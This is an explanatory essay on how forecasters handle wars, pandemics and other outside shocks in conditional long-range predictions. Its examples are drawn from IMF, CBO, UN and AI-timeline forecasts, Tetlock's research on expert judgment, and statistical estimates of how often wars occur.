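# How Forecasters Handle Wars, Pandemics and Other Outside Shocks in Conditional Long-Range Predictions

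## What counts as a shock and what a conditional forecast says

Long-range forecasting estimates how a quantity will change over years or decades, or whether and when an event will occur. Finance ministries forecast growth and debt, energy agencies forecast electricity demand, and several research groups now forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach given levels of ability. Most of these forecasts rest on a model, which may be a system of equations, a trend line or just one person's reasoning about what causes what. Every model leaves things out. Wars, pandemics, financial crises and abrupt policy changes are among the most common omissions, and they can affect the outcome more than anything in the model.

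In November 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would be 3.4% at the end of 2022. The actual figure was 9.2%, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. The economists Jennifer Castle and David Hendry, who describe the episode in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, think forecasters can do little about such a shift before it happens. Forecasters can still choose how to treat the possibility. Some assume no such event will occur, and some widen their range of outcomes. Others work out a separate case for each kind of event, and a few also give each case a probability and combine the cases. The last two methods depend on conditional forecasts, which give probabilities or whole distributions for an outcome if a stated condition holds.

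### Outside which model?

An exogenous shock is an event that strongly affects the outcome in question but whose causes lie outside the forecaster's model. Whether an event counts as a shock therefore depends on the model. Ramey (2016), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation*, requires a shock to be independent of the model's other variables, past and present, uncorrelated with other shocks, and either an unanticipated movement or news about a future one. Ramey's example is a geopolitical event that leads to a war, to which government spending and interest rates then respond. The event is the shock in an economic model, but it may be a consequence of other variables in a political scientist's model. Ramey adds in a footnote that if rainfall caused the war, the rainfall is the shock.

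A war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips, is likewise external to a model that extrapolates the growth of computing power, but internal to a model of rivalry between the United States and China in which control of chips is a motive for fighting. In the second model, the probability of war has to vary with the pace of AI, which a trend extrapolation does not account for.

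Two of Ramey's requirements need some adapting for long-range work. *When do common time series estimands have nonparametric causal meaning?* (2019) cites a shorter definition by the economists James Stock and Mark Watson, "unanticipated structural disturbances", but in long-range work "unanticipated" has to include events that people have imagined. Strategists have written about a Taiwan war for decades without knowing whether or when it will come. Ramey requires shocks to be uncorrelated so that the effect of one can be separated from the effect of another. A forecaster adding up risks needs the same requirement to avoid double counting. If a war causes a chip shortage and then a recession, they are one shock with two consequences, and listing them as three independent risks counts that shock three times.

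Castle and Hendry point out that incomplete models can forecast well until an influence the modeller left out changes. A model that omits wars may therefore look excellent for years, so a good record from calm years is weak evidence about how a model will do in a war.

### Disturbances that pass and breaks that last

Some shocks pass and leave the old pattern in place, while others change the process that generates the data, so that relations estimated earlier become misleading. Economists call such a change a structural break. Castle and Hendry single out one form, the location shift, in which the average value of the data changes unexpectedly.

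Suppose a forecaster expects an economy to grow by 2% a year. If a disaster cuts output by 5% in one year and the economy then returns to its earlier trend, the ten-year forecast still holds. A break in the trend that lowers average growth to 0.5% is less visible at first, because each year's growth forecast is only 1.5 percentage points too high. But after ten years, the forecast for the level of output is 16% too high.

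Britain has had an example of each. Castle and Hendry fitted a simple model, which predicts each month's output from the month before, to data from 2017 to 2019 and used it to project 2020. Output fell far below the model's 95% range during the pandemic but recovered most of the loss within about two years. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, productivity did not return to its earlier trend, though the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, repeatedly projected that it would in its five-year forecasts. On a chart, those forecasts look like a hedgehog's spines, each pointing away from the path productivity took. A method that quickly re-estimates the trend from recent data would have cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 3.63 to 1.21.

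One event can do both kinds of damage. A fall in output normally raises unemployment, but during the pandemic the British government's furlough scheme protected jobs, so a model that used the old relation predicted a much larger jump in unemployment than occurred.

While a shock is under way, forecasters often cannot tell whether it is temporary or lasting. Göke, Weibezahn and von Hirschhausen (2021), in *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball*, describe how the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, underestimated new solar installations for a decade even as it kept revising its estimates upwards. They argue that, baffling as this looks in hindsight, it was hard to know at the time whether the latest surplus was a temporary deviation or a lasting trend.

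In *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, Ross (2026) uses cross-impact balance, a method for generating scenarios, to distinguish passing shocks from changes in how the world works. The analyst lists the relevant factors, gives each a few possible states, and fills in a table scoring how strongly each state of one factor favours each state of another. A program then steps through successive periods, moving the factors towards the states with the highest scores. The analyst represents a passing shock by adding one strong jolt in a single period, and a change in how the world works by replacing the table. Ross objects to the usual practice of drawing a high–low band around a central line because the band mixes these sources of variation, so a reader cannot tell which of them made it wide.

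### Four statements that look alike

Readers easily take four kinds of statement about the future for one another. The examples here concern an imaginary AI milestone.

| Statement | Example | What bears on whether it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Overall forecast | The milestone has a 54% chance of arriving by 2035. | Whatever happens by 2035 |
| Conditional forecast | If no major war breaks out by 2035, the chance is 60%. | The outcome, provided that no war breaks out |
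| Baseline | With present policies, steady investment and no war, the milestone arrives in 2033. | The outcome, so far as the assumptions held |
| Scenario | War breaks out in 2029, chip supplies shrink and the milestone slips to 2041. | The reasoning from war to delay |

An overall forecast estimates what will actually happen, weighting every case by its probability. A conditional forecast needs a condition that people can later check, so "a major war" is too vague unless the parties, scale and deadline are specified. A baseline is an institution's central projection under listed assumptions. It is also conditional, but on all of those assumptions together, and institutions rarely estimate how likely that combination is. A scenario is a described course of events, with or without a probability, from which the analyst works out consequences.

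The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published nearly the full set of these forecasts for 2026. The January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) gave a baseline of 3.3% for world growth and listed an escalation of geopolitical tensions among the risks. War broke out in the Middle East at the end of February. The April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) replaced the usual baseline with a "reference forecast" of 3.1%, which assumed that the disruption would fade by the middle of the year. It also estimated that growth would have been 3.4% without the war. The 3.4% figure is a conditional forecast whose condition had already failed, and it is useful for estimating the war's effect on growth. The report also included an adverse scenario with growth of 2.5% and a severe one with growth of about 2%. The executive summary gives no probability for either scenario but states that both become more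 likely the longer the fighting continues.

Nobody can derive an overall forecast from those figures. The IMF wrote that downside risks dominated, which suggests an average below 3.1%, but how far below depends on weights the reader must supply. By July the IMF had lowered its growth figure to 3.0% (Quartz, 2026), and its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* describes the risks as more balanced than in April.

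Writers use the word "scenario" in different ways. Göke and colleagues apply it to any imagined future of the energy system, whether its author considers that future the most probable, merely possible or desirable, and they note that other writers keep it for the alternatives to a central forecast. Ross warns that even when a scenario model is run many times, the share of runs that end in a given state is a frequency within the exercise and should not be read as the probability of that state.

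AI forecasts have also been misreported. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress. By then the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved to 2028, so he gave even odds of an "intelligence explosion" by that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario kept the 2027 date because that was still his mode, the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Several newspapers nevertheless reported a confident prediction for 2027, and later reported a delay because they compared the old mode with a new median. The group described these errors in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

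The same post defined the group's "all-things-considered" forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world, which would make them overall forecasts. In an update later that year, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had not been clear and that some of its authors had been assuming no slowdown by governments. It announced that all its forecasts from then on would be conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The authors still adjust their model's output by judgement and still call the result all-things-considered. One of them cut the model's 70% chance of an "automated coder" (an AI that a leading company would choose to keep over its human programmers) by January 2030 to 60%, because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. That adjustment accounts for possible errors in the model but not for a political slowdown, so the 60% is still a conditional forecast.

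### Weighting the cases and scoring the result

To get from conditional forecasts to an overall one, a forecaster multiplies the figure for each case by the probability of that case and adds up the products. This is the law of total probability. For a milestone M and a war W it reads

P(M) = P(no W) × P(M | no W) + P(W) × P(M | W),

where the upright bar means "given". The cases must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. If the milestone has a 60% chance by 2035 without a major war and 30% with one, and war has a 20% chance, the overall figure is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 54%. It lies 6 points below the no-war figure, and those 6 points are the 20% chance of war times the 30 points that war takes away. A forecaster can safely ignore a shock only if that product is small.

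Observing that a war has broken out gives forecasters evidence about whatever led to it. They get no such evidence if they suppose the war was set from outside, regardless of its usual causes, which statisticians call an intervention, so the probability of a later event can differ between the two cases.

Anyone can score the forecast once the deadline has passed. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the milestone is reached in time, the 54% forecast scores (0.54 − 1)² = 0.21. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. In an example from the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, a forecaster who puts 99% on Yes scores ln 0.01 = −4.6 when the outcome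 is No.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules are not proper. Suppose the score were the probability placed on the actual outcome. Metaculus calculates that someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six would then average 0.72 by reporting the true probability of 17%, but 0.8 by reporting 5%.

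### Hazard rates and long horizons

To estimate a probability like the 20% for war in the example, forecasters commonly start from a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the yearly hazard is a constant h, the chance of at least one occurrence within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. A 2% yearly hazard therefore gives a chance of about 18% over ten years and 33% over twenty. By the same formula, a 20% chance over ten years corresponds to a yearly hazard of about 2.2%.

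Hazards can change over time. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of losing their job at this week's performance review and, if they keep it, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The chance of losing it at some point is 1 − 0.80 × 0.95 = 24%. Similarly, the risk of war is high during a diplomatic crisis and lower afterwards.

Ignoring shocks causes little error over a short horizon but more over a long one. If a war has a 2% yearly risk and would lower the chance of some outcome by 30 points, a forecaster who ignores it overestimates that chance by 0.6 points over one year and by 10 points over twenty. War is also only one kind of shock. With four independent kinds, each with a 2% yearly risk, the chance of a decade without any of them is about 45%, so a ten-year forecast that assumes none will happen describes the less likely case.

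## Forecasts that assume no major shock

Forecasters most often deal with shocks by assuming that none will happen. They often do this without noticing, because extending a trend line fitted to calm years assumes that the calm will continue. Some institutions state the assumption explicitly, but in a short clause that can leave a lot out. People who quote the forecast can easily miss the clause, because it appears in a questionnaire or on a methods page.

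### The clause in surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. Its best-known question asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts (2022) told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and used the same sentence in the 2023 survey.

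In 2023, half of the respondents named the years by which they expected the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each of the 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The average crossed 50% in 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 edition. The group ran another edition in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

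The clause is hard to apply. A world war that closed universities would surely count as a major negative disruption. It is less clear whether a blockade of Taiwan or a law against large training runs would count. The blockade would cut the supply of chips but let most scientists keep working, and the law would stop only one kind of research. Respondents in 2022 had just lived through a pandemic that shut laboratories for months, but the question's wording left unclear whether another one would count. Because the clause excludes only negative disruptions, it rules out events that would delay AI but not events that would speed it up, such as a government crash programme. The conditional median should therefore be earlier than the overall one.

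The question does not cover how likely such a disruption is. In an invented example, a disruption might have a 1.5% chance of occurring each year, or about 30% over the 24 years to 2047, and might cut the chance of reaching the milestone by then from 50% to 25%. The overall probability for 2047 would then be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%, and the overall median would fall some years after 2047.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) stated this condition with its headline figure, but later writers have been less careful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the survey with the 2047 median as the most recent large one but omits the condition from its summary. It presents that median alongside prediction markets and models based on computing power, whose central estimates fall in the 2030s. Prediction markets pay out on what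 happens, so their estimates also reflect the possibility of war. Removing the condition from the survey would move its median later, widening the gap between the researchers and the markets. Differences in how people define the milestone may matter more, though. The same survey gave a median of 2116 for "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts considers a conceptually similar milestone.

### Current law and constant policy

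The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects the US federal budget ten years ahead. Its February 2026 report puts federal debt at 120% of GDP in 2036 "if laws governing taxes and spending generally remained unchanged". The economic forecast reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and laws as of 3 December, and the budget figures add laws in place by 14 January 2026. The projection therefore excludes a tariff announced on 21 November. *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (Towner, 2026), written for the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a fiscal watchdog, describes the exceptions that the word "generally" allows. For example, most temporary tax cuts end on schedule in the projection, but certain temporary food programmes continue past their expiry dates.

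CBO's baseline assumes that current laws will generally stay unchanged. This assumption doesn't mention wars or recessions, but it excludes much of their effect on the budget. Governments respond to large shocks with new laws, as Congress did with trillions of dollars of pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021. CBO publishes no probability that Congress will leave the laws unchanged, but it does publish some alternative cases. CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* works through four economic scenarios, each of which adds between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027–2036. The largest addition is only 1.6% of the baseline total of $24.4 trillion. These figures leave out emergency laws, so they don't measure the budget's whole exposure to shocks.

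CBO is careful to state the condition. *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), the CBO director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, states it in the second paragraph. A headline saying that debt "will reach" 120% of GDP omits the condition and turns a calculation based on existing laws into a prediction about what Congress will do.

The IMF makes a similar assumption for the whole world. Its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* assumes "that established policies of national authorities will be maintained", that most exchange rates stay at their August average, and that oil costs $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. The policy assumption excludes surprise tariffs and stimulus programmes but not a new war. The oil and currency assumptions largely exclude a new war, because one between big economies would move both. The oil assumption is also easier to check than the policy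 assumption, because people can disagree about which policies were "established". The list of assumptions includes no probabilities. A separate box covers the uncertainty around world growth and inflation and works through a scenario for commodity and bond markets.

Population projections run much further, to 2100. The United Nations has published official probabilistic projections since July 2014. *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections* (2015) says they quantify the uncertainty in future fertility and mortality trends. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Methodology* (2024) adds a probabilistic model of migration and also accounts for deaths from conflicts, natural disasters and epidemics, including Covid-19. The UN therefore puts probabilities on more of its assumptions than CBO does. But a range derived from how quickly life expectancy has risen in different countries gives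 little guidance on a nuclear war, and readers probably often mistake it for a range that covers every possibility. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) warns that many users of projections do not consider the assumptions behind them.

One institution's assumption can also end up in another's forecast. Göke and colleagues note that energy scenarios rely on economic forecasts for their assumptions about demand. An energy analyst who uses economists' growth rate may therefore adopt their no-war assumption without ever considering wars.

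### What the assumption is good for

Forecasters have sound reasons for holding conditions fixed. CBO, for example, holds current law fixed in its baseline so that it can isolate what a bill would cost. Suppose deficits come to $24.4 trillion under current law and a proposed tax cut would add $300 billion. If CBO gave the tax cut a 50% chance of passing and built that into the baseline, projected deficits would rise to $24.55 trillion, and the tax cut would appear to cost only $150 billion.

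Keeping the clause the same also makes forecasts comparable. AI Impacts used the same sentence in 2022 and 2023, so if respondents followed the instruction, changes in their views about war or pandemics should not explain any of the 13-year shift in forecasts between the two editions.

Forecasters can narrow a dispute by adopting someone else's assumptions. Göke and colleagues cite research on the German anti-nuclear movement, which used the official economic forecasts in its energy scenarios and so avoided a dispute about growth. According to this research, that choice was decisive for the movement's success, while similar efforts in France failed because they included rigid assumptions about energy consumption. The sociologist Jens Beckert, on whom Göke and colleagues draw, argues that the real purpose of economic forecasts is coordination. Governments, businesses and consumers plan around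 the same numbers, and sharing a forecast partly relieves them of responsibility if their decisions turn out badly. If Beckert is right, people who use a baseline forecast have little reason to examine its assumption that no major shock will occur.

### How experts defend forecasts that fail

If a forecast assumes no major shock but doesn't define one, the forecaster can later excuse a wrong prediction by saying that a shock occurred. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that a prediction that something "might happen", all else equal, is hard to falsify because outside the laboratory "ceteris paribus is never satisfied".

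The psychologist Philip Tetlock had by then spent decades recording what experts do with this freedom. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts about conflict between states, growth in emerging markets, the stability of multi-ethnic countries and similar subjects. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than giving each outcome a one-in-three chance.

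Tetlock had published some of the forecasts in a 1999 paper. In 1988 he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, an economist's summary of the paper, reports that experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

The experts who had been wrong explained their errors in several ways. Some said the conditions of the forecast had never been met, because a government had not really carried out the reform whose effects they had predicted. Others accepted that the conditions had been met but blamed an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen. Some said they had been almost right, arguing for example that Soviet communism might have survived if the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev had succeeded. Others said that only the timing was off and the event would still come. Some decided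 that politics is impossible to predict, despite the high probabilities they had given at the start, and others claimed to have made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side.

Any of these explanations could be true in a particular case. But Tetlock compared experts who were wrong with those who were right, and found evidence that experts use the explanations selectively. Those whose predictions had come true very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong, although the same coup had come just as close to refuting them. Tetlock described the pattern in the subtitle of a 1998 paper, "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". In another study, he asked experts how they would react if a research team announced new historical evidence, and he varied at random which side the evidence favoured. They became sceptical only when it went against their views. Because the variation was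 random, their scepticism cannot be explained by one camp facing weaker evidence.

The defences let experts who had the most reason to be surprised keep nearly as much confidence in their theories as the others. In the book, Tetlock compared such changes of mind with Bayes' rule, which gives how far evidence should change a belief. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 10% chance, while the rival theory gives it 50%. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10) = 44%. Tetlock sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. After a surprise, Collins reports, foxes made about 59% of the prescribed change and hedgehogs 19%. In this example, the fox would end up 59% sure of the theory and the hedgehog 73%.

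Tetlock also adjusted the scoring to allow for "right mistakes", but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes. Bad timing can't explain the hedgehogs' errors as a group either, because they held conflicting ideologies and only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading in the long run.

These experts answered anonymously and had nothing to compete for, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not designed to bring out the experts' best work. In a tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2013, the winning team's forecasters showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters do. They answered precise questions and received regular scores. Their questions also had to resolve during the tournament, which left far less time for a shock than a forecast for 2047 does.

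### When the defence is right

Sometimes an outside shock really is to blame for a failed forecast. The Bank of England's error in forecasting inflation after the invasion of Ukraine is weak evidence about how well the Bank understood the British economy in peacetime. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a chapter first printed in 2002, Tetlock investigates whether such defences are rational and does not assume that they are all excuses.

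A forecaster who assumed no major shock can be right that a war leaves the conditional forecast untested, but the overall forecast still has to be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 90% chance without a war and 50% with one, and gives war a 2% chance. War breaks out and the outcome fails to occur. This is not evidence against the 90%, which applied only if there was no war. But the overall forecast was 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89%, which earns a Brier score of 0.80, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The war also counts against the 2% estimate. If a rival had put the chance of war at 20%, the outbreak was ten times as likely under the rival's estimate.

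Readers can judge the defence only if they know which shocks the forecaster excluded beforehand, how large those shocks had to be, and how likely the forecaster thought they were. The published clauses differ a good deal on these points.

| Institution | What the clause excludes | Threshold | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Unnamed disruptions to science | "Major" | None |
| CBO | Changes in law after stated dates | Any change, with some exceptions | None |
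| IMF | Changes in policy, oil prices and exchange rates | Exact for oil and currencies, vague for policy | None in the list of assumptions |
| United Nations | Departures from projected fertility, mortality and migration | Numerical | Given for the trends |

If an outside shock exempts failed predictions from scoring, it must also exempt successful ones. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence and 60 come true. If the forecaster blames outside shocks for 25 of the 40 failures and excludes them, the record becomes 60 out of 75, or 80%, and looks perfectly calibrated. A definition of "shock" fixed in advance would have excluded some of the successes too.

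### Rewriting a vague clause

The main weakness of the AI Impacts clause is that it is partly circular, because if AI progress stalls, a forecaster can cite the stall as proof that science was disrupted. A new clause should name causes that people can observe without looking at AI progress. A halt in production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would be a better threshold than a collapse in chip sales, which would also happen if AI disappointed its investors. For war, the clause could use the yearly counts of battle deaths from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project.

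Some shocks are best left off the list of events that cancel a forecast. Covid-19 closed laboratories around the world, yet OpenAI published GPT-3, a landmark language model, in May 2020. Cancelling every AI forecast because of a pandemic would discard useful evidence.

The clause must also specify what happens if the milestone comes first and a war follows. Suppose the listed events together have a 4% chance per year, and the milestone has a 10% chance in each year until it arrives. If the forecast covers only decades with no listed event, the chance of the milestone is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%. If the rules instead count any milestone that precedes the first listed event, the chance among the remaining forecasts is 70%, because an early success stands even if war breaks out later. Either rule is workable, but respondents who assume different rules will give different answers. The version below uses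 the first rule, which discards some successes. With these figures, the answer to its last question would be 0.96¹⁰ = 66%.

> This forecast assumes that none of the following happens between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036. (a) Fighting between China and either Taiwan or the United States causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in one calendar year, by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count. (b) TSMC's factories in Taiwan stop production for at least 90 days in a row. (c) A law in the United States or China bans companies, for six months or more, from training AI models with more computing power than the largest existing model required. Any of these events cancels the forecast, even if it happens after the milestone is reached. No other event, including a pandemic or recession, cancels it. What is the probability that none of the listed events will happen?

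## Estimating how often wars, pandemics and economic disasters occur

To estimate the chance that a decade passes without a given kind of war, a forecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often such wars have occurred. The arithmetic is short, but the answer can change severalfold depending on which wars the forecaster counts and how far back the count begins.

### From a count to a probability

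The forecaster first defines the event, with a threshold such as 1,000 battle deaths, and chooses a past period and a population, such as the whole world or a list of countries. They divide the number of events by the number of years to get a yearly rate, λ. They then project that rate over the forecast period and adjust the result for whatever is unusual about the present.

The projection normally assumes a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The chance of exactly k events in t years is then

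P(k) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). Two events in 200 years give a rate of 1% a year and a 9.5% chance of at least one more in the next ten years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, proposed this model for wars in the mid-20th century. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested it on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between them were consistent with a constant rate.

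The formula treats λ as known, which is unreasonable after only two events. A Bayesian version starts with a prior, expressed as a imaginary events in b imaginary years, and adds the k real events in T real years. The chance of at least one event in the next t years becomes

P = 1 − [(b + T) / (b + T + t)]^(a + k).

A common prior adds half an event and no years to the record. With two events in 200 years, the chance of at least one event in the next ten years is then 1 − (200/210)^2.5, or about 11.5%. This estimate is very uncertain. Under the same prior, there is a 95% chance that the true yearly rate lies between 0.2% and 3.2%, which would make the ten-year chance 2% at the low end and 27% at the high end.

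The prior matters most when the period studied contains no events. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so dividing events by years gives a rate of zero, which few people would accept as a forecast. After 81 years without nuclear use, the chance of use in the next ten years is 5.7% with a prior equivalent to half an event and 11% with a prior equivalent to one event, and we can't tell from the record which prior is better.

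### What to count, and from when

Small changes in definition greatly affect the estimate. In the example, a stricter threshold that excludes one of the two events lowers the ten-year chance from 11.5% to 7%, and a looser one that adds three events raises it to 24%. If both events fell in the last 100 years and the forecaster counts only those years, the chance is 21%.

Real wars show the same sensitivity. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) collected 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and measured the average time between conflicts above various casualty thresholds. They used both the recorded casualties and casualties scaled to today's world population, so that a war that killed 1% of humanity in any century counts as 72 million deaths. The Poisson formula converts these average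 times into the chance of such a conflict within ten years.

| Casualties, at least | Average gap, as recorded | Ten-year chance, as recorded | Average gap, scaled | Ten-year chance, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 24 years | 34% | 10 years | 65% |
| 5 million | 93 years | 10% | 35 years | 25% |
| 10 million | 133 years | 7% | 52 years | 17% |
| 50 million | 346 years | 3% | 104 years | 9% |

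Scaling by population is disputed. Clauset objects that it assumes every additional person adds equally to violence everywhere, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Because population has grown so fast, scaling also makes violence appear to decline almost regardless of the data. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, defend scaling by comparison with homicide. India has many more killings than El Salvador but a far lower rate, and both facts are useful. A forecaster whose question sets a threshold in absolute deaths should be wary of scaled figures, since they are suitable for that question only if wars grow in proportion to population.

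The start date matters as much. Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold met by the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 24 large wars from 1823 to 2003, which implies a 73% chance of at least one in any ten years. Counting from 1914 raises the estimate to 81%, while counting from 1940, which excludes the Second World War because it began in 1939, lowers it to 54%.

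Researchers also have to choose what counts as one war. Cirillo and Taleb point out that historians put generations of separate campaigns under one name, such as the Mongol invasions. A rule that cuts off any event after 25 years would split one enormous war into several smaller ones, but they see no good reason to prefer 25 years to 17. The same death threshold can also represent different amounts of fighting in different periods. Spagat and colleagues discuss the argument that better military medicine now saves soldiers who would once have died, so a modern war needs heavier fighting than a Victorian one to reach 1,000 battle deaths.

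When a question concerns a particular country, the estimated rate depends on which countries are counted. Of the 21 candidates that one group of forecasters considered in 1997, two had become declared nuclear powers by 2022, a rate of about 10%. Counting all of the roughly 190 countries would lower the rate to about 1%, but most of the additions would be unlikely candidates such as Iceland and Fiji. The narrower list is more informative, although choosing it takes some judgement about which countries might want nuclear weapons.

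Battle deaths are the wrong measure for many forecasts. A blockade of Taiwan might kill few people but still stop chip exports, and a count of deadly wars would not include it.

### Heavy tails and lost records

The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, according to figures in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). The Second World War killed 16.6 million. That war alone adds 175,000 deaths to the average across all 95 wars, which is 22 times the median.

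The distribution of war deaths is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Clauset fits a power law to the larger wars, in which the share of wars with at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−0.53). Wars with at least ten times as many deaths are therefore only 3.4 times as rare. To show how strange this is, he imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with today's average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

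Averages from short records are misleading when rare catastrophes cause most of the harm. If violence kills 10,000 people in a country in an ordinary year, and each year has a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million, the true average is about 110,000 deaths a year. But 61% of 50-year records would contain no catastrophe and give an average of 10,000. The other records would give an average that is too high, often by a lot.

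Cirillo and Taleb try to correct for this. Their fitted curve for war casualties has such a heavy tail that its average is infinite, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore cap the curve at the world's population and calculate its average. For conflicts above 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, this gives an average of 37 million, about twice the average in the data. The correction depends heavily on the curve's shape for wars larger than any yet fought, so the conclusion that the true average is higher than the one in the data is more trustworthy than the factor of two.

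To explain the heavy tail, Clauset and colleagues divided each year's death toll in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 by the previous year's. In civil wars, tenfold increases were about as common as tenfold decreases, and the smaller sample of wars between states showed no clear difference. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while wars between states remained at risk of escalating further. Forecasters can therefore infer little about a war's final size from its first year.

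This suggests forecasting the outbreak of a war separately from its size, as the political scientist Bear Braumoeller did in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). Ohio State University summarised his findings in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019). He found that if wars keep breaking out at 50 a century, there is a 13% chance per century that at least one will kill more than 1% of the world's population in battle. That is about a 0.28% chance for each war, since 1 − (1 − 0.0028)^50 is 13%.

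Records also leave out some of the worst events because nobody survived to keep them. If a plague strikes 10 of 100 towns and wipes out 6 of them, archives survive in 94 towns, and 4 of those mention the plague. A historian who counts archives will put the rate at about 4% when it was 10%. No human record can contain an event that killed everyone, so the absence of one is poor evidence that the risk is small. Cirillo and Taleb's data omit wars among the peoples of the Americas before Europeans arrived, for lack of written sources. They think few of the very largest wars are missing in this way, and when they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, the tail stayed just as heavy in over 99% of trials. That test covers only random gaps, so it cannot rule out losses concentrated among the deadliest events.

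### Have large wars become rarer?

No war since 1945 has come near the size of the two world wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "Long Peace" in 1986. A forecaster who counts wars from 1823 will overestimate the risk of another war that large if the risk has fallen, while one who counts only from 1945 will underestimate it if the peace is luck.

In an analysis first published in 2018, Clauset tested whether chance alone could explain the relative peace of 1940–2003. He kept the dates of the 95 wars, gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch at least as peaceful as 1940–2003, with no more than five large wars in 64 years, and 11% contained a burst of violence like that of 1914–1939. A long peace is therefore unremarkable even if the underlying risk of war has not changed.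 Clauset calculated that the current one would have to last about another century to become statistically significant. The same model, which assumes a constant risk, gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, or about 5.5% per decade.

Cirillo and Taleb reach a similar conclusion from their longer record. Wars with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average. At that rate, 60 years without one has a probability of 52%, so such a gap is almost no evidence of a decline. Braumoeller found no long-term decline in the frequency or deadliness of war. In a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), he wrote that the median rate at which conflicts begin quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half.

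Spagat and colleagues think Braumoeller and Clauset were wrong to use the Correlates of War dataset. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, its list of wars between states includes only belligerents that Britain or France recognised as states. China therefore appears peaceful until 1884, despite the Opium Wars. These omissions make the 19th century look calmer than it was and hide any later decline. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that includes civil wars fought between armies. Up to 1950, an average of 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 wars would have begun from 1951 to 2011, and the probability of seeing as few as the 49 that did is below 0.0001.

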